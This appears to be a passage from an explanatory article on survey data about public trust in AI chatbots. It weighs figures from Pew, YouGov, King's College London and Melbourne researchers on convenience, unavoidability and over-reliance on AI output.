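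Some people use chatbots they distrust, partly because chatbots are convenient. The most common use in Pew's survey was searching for information, which 42% of American adults do. A person who looks up a recipe with a chatbot can notice if it is wrong and lose only a few minutes. But low stakes cannot fully explain distrustful use, since 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, ask for medical advice.

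Some people have little choice about using AI. In the King's College London survey, 70% of British adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, and 42% deliberately limited their use of it. Many search engines place AI summaries above their results without users asking for them, and 60% of American adults read these summaries. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind at work if they did not use AI.

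The survey questions may also measure something other than trust in the products people use. In a British poll from December 2025, YouGov found that 34% of adults used AI frequently but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. People can ask a chatbot to improve an email without trusting it to do either. In the same poll, 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, which is a sensible precaution with a system that makes mistakes.

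Questions about particular products would be more informative. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures how far people trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing". This identifies the company, but "the right thing" is still vague. To explain chatbot use, a pollster would do better to ask a chatbot's users whether they expect correct answers and whether they check them.

Forty-two percent of employees who use AI at work told the Melbourne researchers that they at least sometimes rely on its output without evaluating it, and another 24% said they do so rarely. Thirty-one percent said AI had at least sometimes led them to make mistakes. Some people who tell pollsters they are wary of AI may therefore still rely on it too much, and a campaign to raise their stated trust could make that worse.
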